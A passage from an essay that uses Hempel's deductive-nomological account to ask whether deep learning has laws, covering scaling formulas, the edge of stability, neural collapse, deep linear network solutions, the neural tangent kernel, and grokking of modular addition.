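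A narrower generalisation seems to hold up better. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data have much the same abilities if they reach the same loss, even if their sizes or architectures differ. One could therefore deduce a model's test score from the score of another model with the same loss and training data. But somebody has to test that other model first, and the deduction doesn't explain either score. Sailors could similarly predict high tide by a rule before anyone could explain the tides.

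### The edge of stability

Another candidate law concerns how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. Its central number follows from a short calculation. Suppose there is a single weight w, and the loss is ½λw², so that the best value of w is 0 and λ measures the curvature. The slope of the loss is λw, so gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weight like this:

w(new) = w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

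The error shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which requires the curvature λ to be below 2/η. With η = 0.1, the threshold is 20. If the curvature is 19, each step multiplies the error by −0.9, so w jumps back and forth across the minimum but gets closer to it. If the curvature is 21, each step multiplies the error by −1.1, and after 50 steps the error is more than 100 times larger.

In a network with many weights, the curvature depends on the direction in which the weights move, and researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness. Simon and colleagues describe experiments from 2021 in which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained several image classifiers with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training examples at every step. The sharpness rose to about 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value. The loss continued to fall over the longer run, although the simple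 calculation implied that training would diverge.

It doesn't diverge because the loss of a real network is not exactly quadratic, so the curvature changes as the weights move. Alex Damian and colleagues gave a general account of this in 2022. The loss ½vw², in which a second weight v sets the curvature for w, illustrates the basic mechanism. Each step reduces v by ½ηw², because a lower v reduces the loss whenever w is not zero. Suppose η = 0.1, v = 21 and w = 1. At first w oscillates with growing size, but the larger it gets, the faster v falls. After ten steps, v drops below 2/η = 20 and w, which has grown to about 1.8, begins to shrink. In a real network, the sharpness also tends to rise during training, and the two tendencies balance near 2/η.

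In 2025, Cohen and colleagues showed that the path of the weights in this regime is close to a smooth average path plus oscillations, and predicted it quantitatively. The initial rise in sharpness remains unexplained for realistic networks, although mathematicians have proved that it occurs in some linear networks.

The edge of stability meets Hempel's demands better than most of the other candidates. The threshold is a theorem, but the claim that networks approach it and stay there is empirical. This claim mentions no particular network or dataset, and it supports claims about untried cases. If the engineers had used a learning rate of 0.05, for example, the sharpness should have settled near 40 instead of 20. The claim's scope is limited because most practical training uses small batches of examples and more complicated learning rules, for which 2/η is not the right threshold.

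### Neural collapse and conserved quantities

Neural collapse is a regularity in the last hidden layer of image classifiers. Late in training, the activations for all images of one class cluster around their average, and the averages for the different classes end up equally far apart. With three classes they form an equilateral triangle, and with four a regular tetrahedron. Simon and colleagues report that theorists have since explained this arrangement as the one that minimises a common type of loss when training also slightly penalises large weights. This explains how the classes are arranged, but not which class the network assigns to a given image.

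Conservation laws follow from symmetries. If a ReLU unit has one incoming weight u and one outgoing weight v, doubling u and halving v changes no output, and so leaves the loss L the same. The same holds for multiplying u and dividing v by any positive number, which implies that u × ∂L/∂u = v × ∂L/∂v. If the weights move continuously down the slope of the loss, u² changes at the rate −2u × ∂L/∂u and v² at the rate −2v × ∂L/∂v. These rates are equal, so u² − v² never changes. If u starts at 2 and v at 1, the difference remains 3 throughout training, whatever the data.

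This result is very general, but it assumes continuous training, and computers train networks in discrete steps. Each step changes u² − v² by η² times the difference between the squared slopes, so the conservation law is only approximately true. The law also holds equally for training on poems and on mammograms, so by itself it cannot explain why the two produce different networks.

### What it would take to explain a law

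On the DN account, we explain why a scaling law holds by deducing it from more general laws. But Hempel and Oppenheim wrote in a footnote, which Páez quotes, that explaining laws raises "peculiar problems for which we can offer no solution at present". One problem is that any law can be deduced from a premise that combines it with an unrelated law, and such a deduction explains nothing. Kepler's laws follow from Kepler's laws combined with Boyle's law, and the Chinchilla formula follows from "the Chinchilla formula holds and springs obey Hooke's law". Páez thinks philosophers are no closer to a solution now.

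The derivation by Cagnetta and colleagues is clearly better than that, though Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions don't capture why. It derives a fact about networks from facts about text, and it yields further predictions that the experiments could have contradicted. A critic could object that it assumes part of what it explains, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimate γ from the losses of trained networks. They do this because counting how often each long sequence occurs would need far too much text. But γ describes how the loss of one well-trained model depends on context length, while the derived exponent describes how the loss depends on the amount of training data. Estimates from models of very different designs also agreed, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

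Simon and colleagues find it encouraging that physicists discovered many laws by measurement and explained them only later. Their examples include Kepler's and Boyle's laws, and Boyle's is the closer parallel to deep learning. Kepler's laws describe the motion of individual planets, whereas Boyle's law relates the pressure of a gas to its volume at a constant temperature, and nobody can deduce from it where any molecule will go. The regularities they collect are also mostly about averages and other summary quantities, and they consider it almost hopeless to build theories that follow individual weights in practical systems. They also warn that most summary quantities don't seem to follow any simple law.

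### Which candidates qualify?

None of the candidates meets the strict standard for a law, which must be exactly true and refer to no particular things. The table compares how they fall short.

| Candidate | Supports claims about untried cases | Free of particular references | Exactly true | Derived from something more general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling formula with constants | Yes, but less reliably far beyond the fitted runs | No, the constants depend on the dataset | No | Only the data exponent, in small experiments |
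| Edge of stability | Yes, in full-batch training | Yes | No | The plateau, but not the rise towards it |
| Neural collapse | Yes, for classifiers late in training | Yes | No | Yes, for one type of loss and with a penalty on large weights |
| Conservation of u² − v² | Yes | Yes | Only for continuous training | Yes, from a symmetry |

Deep learning has laws that can serve as premises in deductions, if approximate laws of limited scope are acceptable. One is the edge of stability, according to which a network trained for long enough by full-batch gradient descent will have a sharpness of about 2 divided by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the sharpness will therefore be about 20. This deduction explains an outcome of training without using any of the network's weights as premises. Requiring laws to be exactly true would also rule out Newtonian explanations of the planets' motions.

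The more serious limitation is that these laws describe quantities such as loss, sharpness or the distance between class averages, which do not determine what a network does with a particular prompt or whether it has a general trait such as sycophancy. Suppose that some type of question accounts for one token in a million, and that two language models differ only there. One gives the honest answer a probability of 0.5, and the other gives it 0.005. The second model's loss on those tokens is higher by ln 100, or about 4.6, but its average loss is higher by only 0.0000046. When Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the Chinchilla data, they could read each loss to within about 0.01, which is roughly two thousand times larger than the difference between the two models' average losses.

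## Can the course of learning be derived from the training set-up?

Average loss and sharpness do not determine what a network has learned, but the training set-up determines the weights, and the weights determine the behaviour. One could therefore derive the behaviour by running the training program again with the same random seed, though this would be like proving a theorem by checking every case. *Neural networks* (2023) describes a better derivation as a "gold standard" of understanding. It would be an exact solution for the error on training examples and new ones throughout training, for networks of any depth and data of any structure. Nobody has such a solution, but researchers have solved some simplified networks exactly, and one of these solutions shows which categories a network will learn first.

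### A network simple enough to solve

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks, which omit the fixed function φ, so each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. With one hidden layer, such a network returns W₂W₁x. It can't compute anything a single layer couldn't, because the product of two matrices is another matrix. But it learns differently, because a change to a weight in one layer has more effect if the weights in the other layer are large.

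The training data define a table of correlations between inputs and desired outputs. The singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits this table into patterns, each of which links a group of inputs with a group of outputs. A number called the singular value, s, measures how strong a pattern is. The derivation makes three assumptions:

- The inputs are whitened, which means that they are uncorrelated and all on the same scale.
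- The initial weights are small and aligned with the patterns, so that each pattern has its own path through the hidden layer.
- Training is gradient flow, in which the weights change continuously rather than in steps.

The patterns then don't affect one another. Each behaves like a tiny network with one weight u into the hidden layer and one weight v out of it, and the network represents the pattern with strength a = uv. Training raises a from near zero to s. Its course follows in four steps, where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate:

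1. The loss for the pattern is ½(s − uv)².
2. Moving down the slope of this loss gives τ du/dt = v(s − uv) and τ dv/dt = u(s − uv).
3. These equations keep u² − v² constant, like the conservation law for ReLU units. If u and v start out equal, they stay equal, so u² and v² are both equal to a.
4. By the product rule, τ da/dt = (u² + v²)(s − uv) = 2a(s − a).

The solution is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a(0) − 1) × e^(−2st/τ))

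The pattern is half learned (a = s/2) at t = (τ/2s) × ln(s/a(0) − 1). With τ = 1 and a(0) = 0.01, a pattern with s = 3 is half learned at t = ln(299)/6 ≈ 0.95, and one with s = 1 at t = ln(99)/2 ≈ 2.30. When the stronger pattern is half learned, the weaker one has reached 6% of its final strength.

This order comes from the hidden layer. In a network with a single layer, the equation is τ da/dt = s − a, so if a starts at zero, every pattern is half learned at t = τ ln 2 ≈ 0.69τ, whatever its strength.

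Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations on artificial data. It was a good approximation for linear networks that started from small random weights, which are not aligned with the patterns. It also roughly matched a network with tanh (S-shaped) units, though they warned that this match was "likely to be problem dependent". Later work, such as *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), uses linear modules to study how ReLU networks learn.

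### Broad categories before fine ones

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, applied the solution to a network that learns the properties of living things. Suppose, in a slightly expanded version of their example, that the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals can move, and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. There is one input for each item. With the same τ and a(0) as before, the formula gives these times:

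| Pattern | Singular value | Half learned at t |
|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.05 |
| Animals versus plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 1.49 |
| Canary versus salmon | 1 | 2.30 |
| Oak versus rose | 1 | 2.30 |

The network therefore learns to tell animals from plants before it learns to tell a canary from a salmon. To show that this order doesn't depend on the example, Saxe and colleagues generated data from a model of evolution, in which properties pass down a family tree and occasionally change along a branch. They calculated that broader distinctions have larger singular values in such data. They call learning broad distinctions before fine ones an "inevitable consequence" of how deep networks learn from hierarchical data.

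"Hierarchical" has to be read narrowly here. If birds and fish differ sharply enough, that distinction can have a larger singular value than the one between animals and plants, and the network will learn it first. The more general result is that the network learns strong patterns before weak ones, and whether the strong patterns are also the broad ones depends on the data.

The solution also predicts temporary mistakes. In the example, one item in four and one animal in two can fly. A network that has learned what animals have in common, but not how a canary differs from a salmon, will therefore give "the salmon can fly" a value of up to ½. With the numbers above, this value starts near 0, climbs to about 0.30 at t ≈ 1.8 and then returns to 0. If a(0) is one millionth, the stages are further apart and the value reaches about 0.48. A single-layer network never goes through this stage, because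 it learns all the patterns at the same rate. The training data contain no flying salmon, so someone who saw only the data and the final network would have no reason to expect the mistake.

Saxe and colleagues derived a condition for whether a network learns a category at all. Suppose that each of K features is present with probability p in M items that belong to a category, and that features otherwise occur with a lower probability q. For a table of N items and F features, they define the category's coherence as

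C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × MK / √(NF)

A deep linear network doesn't learn a category if the category's coherence, C, is 1 or less. In a data set of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.2 so that the first factor is 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of 1.26, and the network distinguishes it from the noise. A category of 30 items and 30 features has a coherence of 0.71, so the network doesn't learn it.

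### Where the law is

These derivations explain why training produced a certain behaviour, and they use no trained weights as premises. The conclusion follows deductively, and simulations could have contradicted it. The bridge principle is also unusually clear. "The network distinguishes animals from plants" means the value of a for that pattern has passed some threshold, such as half of s.

It is less obvious which premise is the law, but the empirical law is again that computers carry out their programs. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, an essay by a researcher in this area, contends instead that "we already know the fundamental laws" of deep learning, since gradient descent is the lowest-level description that matters. But engineers choose gradient descent and could have chosen another rule, so it belongs to the training set-up, along with the data. The empirical law and the mathematics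 together imply a generalisation about every deep linear network that satisfies the three assumptions. The generalisation names no particular network or dataset, and it supports claims about untried cases. For example, if canaries and salmon had shared fewer properties, the network would have separated them sooner relative to the distinction between animals and plants.

The derivation also leaves out most of the irrelevant detail that a forward pass includes. To find when a network learns a pattern, one needs the pattern's strength in the data, its initial strength in the network and the learning rate, but none of the thousands of weights. The flagpole problem remains, because one can also deduce a pattern's strength in the data from when the network learned it.

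The requirement that the premises be true is the most serious difficulty. Inputs can be exactly whitened, but computers train networks in discrete steps, initial weights are normally random, and networks used for practical work almost always have nonlinear units.

### The neural tangent kernel

Another way to simplify training keeps the nonlinear units and assumes instead that the weights hardly move. The output for an input x then changes almost in proportion to the change in the weights θ from their initial values θ₀:

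f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output for x would change with each weight. A training step on another example, x′, moves the weights along ∇f(x′; θ₀), so it changes the output for x in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), measures how much training on one example affects the output for another. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) summarises their central result, which is that as the hidden layers of a plain network become infinitely wide, the NTK approaches a fixed function that depends only on the number of layers, and it stays the same throughout training.

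Once K is fixed, training becomes kernel regression, an older statistical method whose final result has a formula. Suppose the network's outputs start at zero and the only training example is x₁, with a desired output of 4. If K(x₁, x₁) = 2 and K(x, x₁) = 1, training raises the output for x₁ to 4 and the output for the new input x to 4 × 1/2 = 2. With more examples, finding the final outputs means solving a set of linear equations. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the change to kernel regression replaces a difficult optimisation problem with a convex one, in which every local minimum is also a global one.

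So the architecture, the initial weights and the data yield the network's output for any input, including inputs it never saw in training. Theorists can also predict the average error on new inputs. The kernel splits the function the network should learn into components, each with an eigenvalue λ. In one version of the calculation, a network trained on n examples learns roughly a fraction λ/(λ + κ) of each component, where κ is set so that these fractions add up to n. If κ is 0.1, the network learns 90% of a component with λ = 0.9 but only 9% of one with λ = 0.01. Simon and colleagues report that predictions based on the kernel match experiments closely, and that for realistic data the predictions show why typical models tend to learn simple functions.

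However, predictions based on the kernel often overestimate how much data an ordinary network needs. With K fixed, a network can't learn features, because its hidden layers represent each input the same way after training as before.

### Lazy and rich training

The approximation fails for the tiny network with weights u and v when both weights start small. The network's output is uvx, so its kernel is K(x, x′) = (u² + v²)xx′. With u = v = 0.1, K starts at 0.02xx′. By the time the network has learned a pattern with s = 1, both weights are close to 1 and K has grown a hundredfold. A calculation that held K at its initial value would predict that the patterns with s = 3 and s = 1 were both half learned at t ≈ 34. In fact, the pattern with s = 3 is half learned first, at t = 0.95, and the pattern with s = 1 is half learned at t = 2.30.

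Now suppose that u starts at 10 and v at 0. To learn the pattern with s = 3, v only has to rise to about 0.3, while u rises to 10.005. K changes by less than 0.2%, so the kernel calculation is almost exact. It correctly predicts that both patterns are half learned at about t = 0.007. The same architecture, trained on the same data, no longer learns the stronger pattern first. The derivation that broad categories are learned before fine ones therefore needs the premise that the initial weights are small.

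Researchers call training lazy when the weights and hidden activations barely change, and rich when the network learns features. In wide networks, which one occurs depends on how the last layer scales the sum of its inputs. Suppose the network sums the contributions of 10,000 units and multiplies the total by 1 divided by the square root of the width, or 0.01. To raise the output by 1, each contribution needs to rise by only 0.01 if they all move together, so training is lazy. If the network instead multiplies the total by 1 divided by the width, each contribution has to rise by 1, so the units must change substantially.

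An experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues, which Simon and colleagues repeated, shows the difference in a network of only 200 units. The network learned to imitate another network with three units. When its output was multiplied by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the directions of those three units. With a multiplier of 30, the loss fell but the weights hardly moved. Deriving only the fall in the loss would therefore miss how the two runs differed.

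The lazy regime may still be relevant to practice. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a smaller dataset) is close to linear in the weights. Theorists have no comparably general theory of rich training in networks that are also nonlinear in their inputs, but they have solved special cases, such as two-layer networks whose units square their sums. According to Primorski dnevnik's *Prišli do prelomnega odkritja o tem, kako se UI uči*, a team led by the physicist Jean Barbier published a result in July on how much data one type of deep network needs to work well.

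### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues want to build these solutions, together with regularities such as scaling laws and the edge of stability, into a single theory, learning mechanics, which they say should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. The first requirement comes close to Hempel's ideal, because a fundamental theory starts from a description of training and eventually derives any assumption it makes along the way. Being humble means stating where the theory stops working. Simon and colleagues expect it to fail for many small or hand-built networks, such as the XOR network, whose behaviour is the easiest to deduce from the weights.

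The theory would cover training, hidden representations and final weights, but it would deliberately omit detail, as a map does, because a map at full resolution would be as big as the world. The theory would also favour accurate predictions about the average case over guarantees about the worst case. It might therefore explain why networks trained in a certain way usually acquire a trait, but it would not entail that a particular network has it.

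Simon and colleagues look to mechanistic interpretability to answer questions about meaning. It explains a model's behaviour by finding the internal parts that produce it and how they interact. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They think all three are necessary, because a mathematical theory of training is too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. For instance, nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes pictures of cats from dogs, which is why people train networks to do it.

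Under this division of labour, interpretability researchers find mechanisms and theorists explain why training produces them. Theorists could also test interpretability researchers' assumptions, such as that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, or that only a few features matter for any one input. But the division leaves another field to find the bridge principles that a deduction about sycophancy or deception would need.

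The programme's best practical result is a way to choose learning rates for wide networks. Engineers normally have to find a new learning rate when they make a network wider. Theorists worked out how to scale the initial weights and learning rates with width so that training stays in the rich regime. In an experiment with transformers, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant with this scaling as width increased, so engineers could find it on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one.

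### Is such a theory possible?

Simon and colleagues consider several reasons to think that the course of learning can't be derived from the training set-up. One is that capable people have tried for decades without success. They reply that theorists have only recently had so much to measure in large networks, that many more researchers now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. This reply shows that past failure is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to expect success.

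Some critics object that language models are too complicated for a theory of learning. Its proponents answer that theories of separate parts can be useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole, and they cite the work on learning rates. This is a good defence of the research, though a theory of learning rates does not explain why a model flatters its users. Other critics say that the explanation lies in the data. The proponents reply that a theory must cover both the data and how networks learn from them. The category example supports this reply, since the order of learning depends on the singular values of the data, but also on having a hidden layer and small initial weights.

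Readers have disagreed about how much the paper establishes. *Quick paper review*, a response on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the paper makes a better case that there will be some theory than that the theory will be useful or broad. According to the reviewer, learning mechanics has mostly "retrodicted" facts that experiments had already shown, and one can find even the scaling of learning rates by experiment or from simple models. The reviewer also says that engineers who work on language models report that these theories haven't helped them. This evidence is second-hand, but the paper offers few examples of the theories helping.

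On Hempel's account, an explanation can derive a fact that people already knew. The complaint stems from a worry that theorists who know the answer can choose whichever simplification gives it. This worry applies less to the deep linear solution than to most, because its formula gives a whole curve for every pattern and leaves nothing to adjust once the data, the learning rate and the initial weights are known.

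The reviewer's other criticism, which matters more for explaining behaviour, is that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm a particular network has learned, and so could not be used to audit one rigorously. Simon and colleagues would presumably leave that task to interpretability.

*Thoughts on learning mechanics* is more hopeful. It points out that physicists had to infer their fundamental laws from noisy observations, whereas deep learning researchers know the training rule and can measure every weight. It also argues that if different architectures learn similar functions from the same data, the details that distinguish them can't all matter, so the complexity of networks can be reduced. *Learning mechanics*, an announcement from Simon's employer, Imbue, says that no unified framework currently explains why training works or predicts what the resulting networks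 will do.

### Can false premises explain?

Theorists have little alternative to idealising. Alexander Atanasov, a co-author of the paper on learning mechanics, and his colleagues at Harvard recently published a simplified model of learning. Europa Press' *Investigadores de Harvard tratan de desentrañar la caja negra de las IA* (2026) reports that they simplified because exact methods can't yet handle a complete network. But idealised premises fail Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement that premises be true, since no computer has trained a network by gradient flow or run one of infinite width.

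The derivation of Galileo's law from Newton's laws also relies on a false assumption, that gravity is constant. Gravity gets slightly stronger as a body approaches the ground. The resulting error is small over a fall of a few metres, and its size can be calculated from Newton's laws.

This suggests that we can repair some idealised derivations by replacing the false premise with a true one and drawing a less exact conclusion. For the tiny network with s = 3 and a learning rate of 0.01, the gradient-flow formula gives 95 steps for the pattern to be half learned, and ordinary gradient descent takes 96. With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula gives 9.5 steps and gradient descent takes 11. One can therefore deduce from the actual learning rate of 0.01 that the pattern will be half learned after between 90 and 100 steps, and every premise of that deduction can be true. The conclusion that the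 stronger pattern is learned first needs no margin of error in this example.

The same repair works for the neural tangent kernel, K, if training is lazy. Researchers can measure K before and after training. If it has hardly changed, they can replace the premise "K did not change" with "K changed by less than 0.2%". If K has grown a hundredfold, the change is too large to treat as a small error, and the derivation does not explain what happened. The kernel may therefore explain the training of one network but not of another with the same architecture, depending on their initial weights.

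Infinite width is a harder case. Simon and colleagues compare it to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which accurately describes finite amounts of gas. Many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy approximations to infinite ones, which Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. On this view, making a network smaller saves computation but typically worsens its performance. The hypothesis would be false if finite size had a general benefit that couldn't be obtained any other way. Nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise, let alone proved it, so it can't yet provide the margin of error that a sound deduction would need.

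Removing the nonlinear units is a different sort of idealisation, because it changes which functions the network can compute. The match between the formula and the tanh network shows that linear and nonlinear networks can learn in a similar way, but not that they do so for the same reason. A defender could add the premise that, on a certain type of task, nonlinear networks learn patterns in the same order as linear ones. This premise is general and testable, and where it is true the deduction is sound, but it is also an observed regularity that needs explaining. For a trait such as sycophancy, someone would first have to specify which pattern in the training data corresponds to it and how to measure that pattern's strength.

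## Can a learned algorithm be derived from training? The case of modular addition

Researchers know in detail which algorithm small nonlinear networks learn for modular addition, so the task is a good test of whether anyone can deduce a learned algorithm from the training set-up. The task is to add two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and return the remainder on division by p. With p = 5, for example, 3 + 4 gives 2. There are only p² possible input pairs, so an experimenter can train a network on some of them and test it on all the others.

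### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking* that small networks trained on tasks of this kind can go from chance to perfect accuracy on new questions long after they have memorised the training questions. The researchers called this grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo p = 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 questions and used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The network soon answered all the training questions correctly but failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. It could not have done this by memorising, so Nanda and colleagues examined its weights and activations to find out what it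 had learned.

### Adding numbers as angles

The network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles:

1. It turns a into the angle 2πka/p and b into the angle 2πkb/p. The whole number k, the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two angles by identities such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, which gives the sine and cosine of the summed angle.
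3. It gives each possible answer c a score, or logit, of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).
4. It adds up the scores for several frequencies. The answer with the highest total is the most probable.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which makes c the correct remainder. With p = 5 and k = 1, the number 3 has an angle of 216° and 4 has an angle of 288°. They add up to 504°, which is the same direction as 144°, the angle for 2. The scores are:

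| c | a + b − c | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −0.809 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.309 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.809 |

With p = 113, a single frequency separates the answers poorly. At k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. The transformer mainly used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these five count equally, the right answer totals 5 and an answer that is off by one totals −1.97.

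A weighted sum of these five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the logits. Removing everything else instead reduced the loss by 70%, so the remainder was noise that slightly hurt performance.

### Weights from a formula

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve the task without training a network to find them. His network has one hidden layer, and its units square their sums. Each unit has a frequency k and two random angles, α and β. Its weight is cos(2πka/p + α) for the first number, cos(2πkb/p + β) for the second, and cos(2πkc/p + α + β) towards the answer c. The calculation goes as follows:

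1. The unit adds its two input weights, which we can write as cos A and cos B.
2. It squares the sum. The result includes the term 2 cos A cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).
3. Multiplying cos(A + B) by the weight towards c gives ½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), in which α and β cancel.
4. All the other terms still contain α or β. These angles differ randomly between units, so over many units the other terms nearly cancel out, while the useful ones add up.

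This is a deduction from weights to a general behaviour, like the proof for the XOR network. The cancellation is approximate, but a wide enough network answers every question correctly. Gromov then trained networks by ordinary gradient descent and found periodic weights that roughly met the same condition, with the third angle equal to the sum of the other two. The trained networks needed fewer units for perfect accuracy, because training adjusts the angles so that the cancellation is better than with random angles. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends the formula to sums of more than two numbers and reports a similar match with trained networks.

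The formula proves that a network can add in this way, but it doesn't explain why training produces one that does. Gromov had no formula for modular multiplication, although his networks learned it. He also couldn't predict which functions networks would generalise on. For n³ + nm² + m, accuracy on new questions never rose above 1%, even when the network trained on 90% of the table.

### Why training would prefer these weights

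Other weights also give the right answers. A wide enough network can simply store the whole table, for instance. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, tried to derive why training favours the periodic solution. A network's margin is the gap between the score of the right answer and the highest wrong score, on the question where this gap is smallest. Scaling up all the weights widens the gap automatically, so the comparison is between networks whose weights have the same total size. The argument has four steps:

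1. Suppose training penalises large weights. By an earlier theorem of Colin Wei and colleagues, as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the network that best meets the training objective approaches the largest possible margin.
2. The table of questions is symmetric, so one can build the best network out of the best single units. A unit's contribution to the average margin is a sum over frequencies, in which each frequency contributes the product of the unit's three weights at that frequency.
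3. With a fixed budget for the size of its weights, a unit contributes most if it uses one frequency. If it divides the budget equally between two, each product falls to (½)^1.5 ≈ 0.35 of what the full budget would give, for a total of only 0.71.
4. In a network with the largest margin, every unit therefore uses a single frequency, its weights are cosines, and its angles satisfy Gromov's condition. Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 must also appear in at least one unit.

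The theorem assumes at least 4(p − 1) squaring units and training on the whole table. It also assumes a penalty on the sum of the cubed lengths of the units' weight vectors, whereas ordinary weight decay uses squared lengths. When Morwani and colleagues trained networks under these conditions, the margin approached the predicted maximum, nearly every unit settled on a single frequency, and all the frequencies appeared across the network. ReLU networks trained with ordinary weight decay matched the predictions less closely, and a typical unit had about 90% of its strength in one frequency.

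The first step concerns the best possible network, which gradient descent might not reach. Deducing what training produces therefore requires the further premise that gradient descent with a small penalty ends up close to the largest margin. This premise is general and testable, so it is a candidate for a law, but for networks like these its support comes from experiments.

Morwani and colleagues present their result as an explanation of what Nanda's group observed. It explains why the units are periodic, if a transformer comes close enough to satisfying the theorem's assumptions. But for p = 113 the theorem requires all 56 frequencies, and the transformer relied on five. The transformer violates several of the assumptions, so this doesn't refute the theorem, but it leaves the small number of frequencies unexplained.

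### Which frequency comes first

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) derives the features from the course of training. It also assumes a hidden layer of squaring units and training on the whole table, but the training is by gradient flow from very small initial weights. At first the output is close to zero, so the units hardly affect one another. Each unit turns towards the pattern that would most reduce the error, and it grows faster the larger it gets. When the first units become large, the loss drops suddenly and their pattern disappears from the remaining error. The other units then turn towards the next pattern. Kunin and colleagues prove that for modular addition these patterns are single frequencies. The same method reproduces the order of learning in linear networks with one hidden layer.

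Representing each number as a shifted copy of a wave allows some frequencies to be stronger than others. The theory predicts that the network learns the strongest frequencies first. It also gives a minimum waiting time for each frequency that is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so halving the strength multiplies the minimum by eight. In a test with p = 20 and strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, the network learned the frequencies in the predicted order, and the predicted curve closely matched the measured one.

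Most experiments instead give each number its own input, which makes all frequencies equally strong. The random initial weights must then determine which frequency a unit learns. Explaining why a network uses frequencies 14 and 35 rather than 13 and 36 would therefore require including the random seed among the conditions, although explaining why units use single frequencies would not.

Some steps in the derivation are not yet rigorous. Kunin and colleagues have proved only for a simpler type of network that their approximation converges to gradient flow. For modular addition, they also assume that several units with the same frequency become large at the same moment.

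Tian (2024), in *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, studies the same type of network but begins with the set of perfect solutions. He shows how to build these from partial solutions that each meet some of the conditions for zero loss. With p = 113, a solution with six units per frequency needs 336 units, whereas the one that memorises the table needs 12,769. His analysis of training suggests that weight decay favours the smaller solutions. About 95% of the solutions that gradient descent found matched his constructions with four or six units per frequency.

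Tian's conditions guarantee a perfect solution, but a network could solve the task perfectly without meeting them. *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training* (2025), which generalises his approach, acknowledges that other optimal solutions may exist even for this task. Because the match is only 95%, the argument that a particular network has the predicted structure is closer to an inductive-statistical explanation.

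### Explaining the late jump

Morwani's and Kunin's theorems assume training on every question, which leaves no new questions and so no grokking to explain. Nanda and colleagues explained part of grokking by tracking two quantities through training: the loss when only the five final frequencies were kept in the logits, and the training loss when those frequencies were removed. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, ordinary training and test loss barely changed, but the network depended increasingly on the five frequencies. The sudden improvement on test questions came afterwards, while weight decay was removing what the network had memorised.

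This analysis describes how the jump came about in a finished run. Calculating either quantity requires knowing which frequencies the network will end up using, and Nanda and colleagues say they could not predict when the jump would happen. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training.

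The review also describes an account by Vikrant Varma and colleagues (2023) that did yield new predictions. A memorising circuit competes with a generalising one. Memorising more questions requires larger weights, while the general algorithm needs weights of the same size however many questions there are. Weight decay should therefore favour the algorithm only above a certain number of training questions. The account predicts that a network that has already grokked should lose its ability if training continues on too few questions, and that a network trained near the threshold might show a late improvement that stops short of perfect accuracy. Experiments confirmed both predictions. Nobody had observed these effects before, so this is a better example of an explanation that also predicts than any of the theorems about frequencies.

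However, weight decay can't fully explain grokking. Nanda's transformers did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation, but Gromov's simpler networks did.

More recent work tries to derive the whole sequence. Tian's *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) divides it into three stages for two-layer networks. The output layer first memorises the answers using the random hidden units as they are. The hidden units then learn features independently, and finally they interact and fill in the missing features. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes memorisation followed by two stages in which weight decay removes noise and sharpens the frequencies. It still calls the theory of the task incomplete.

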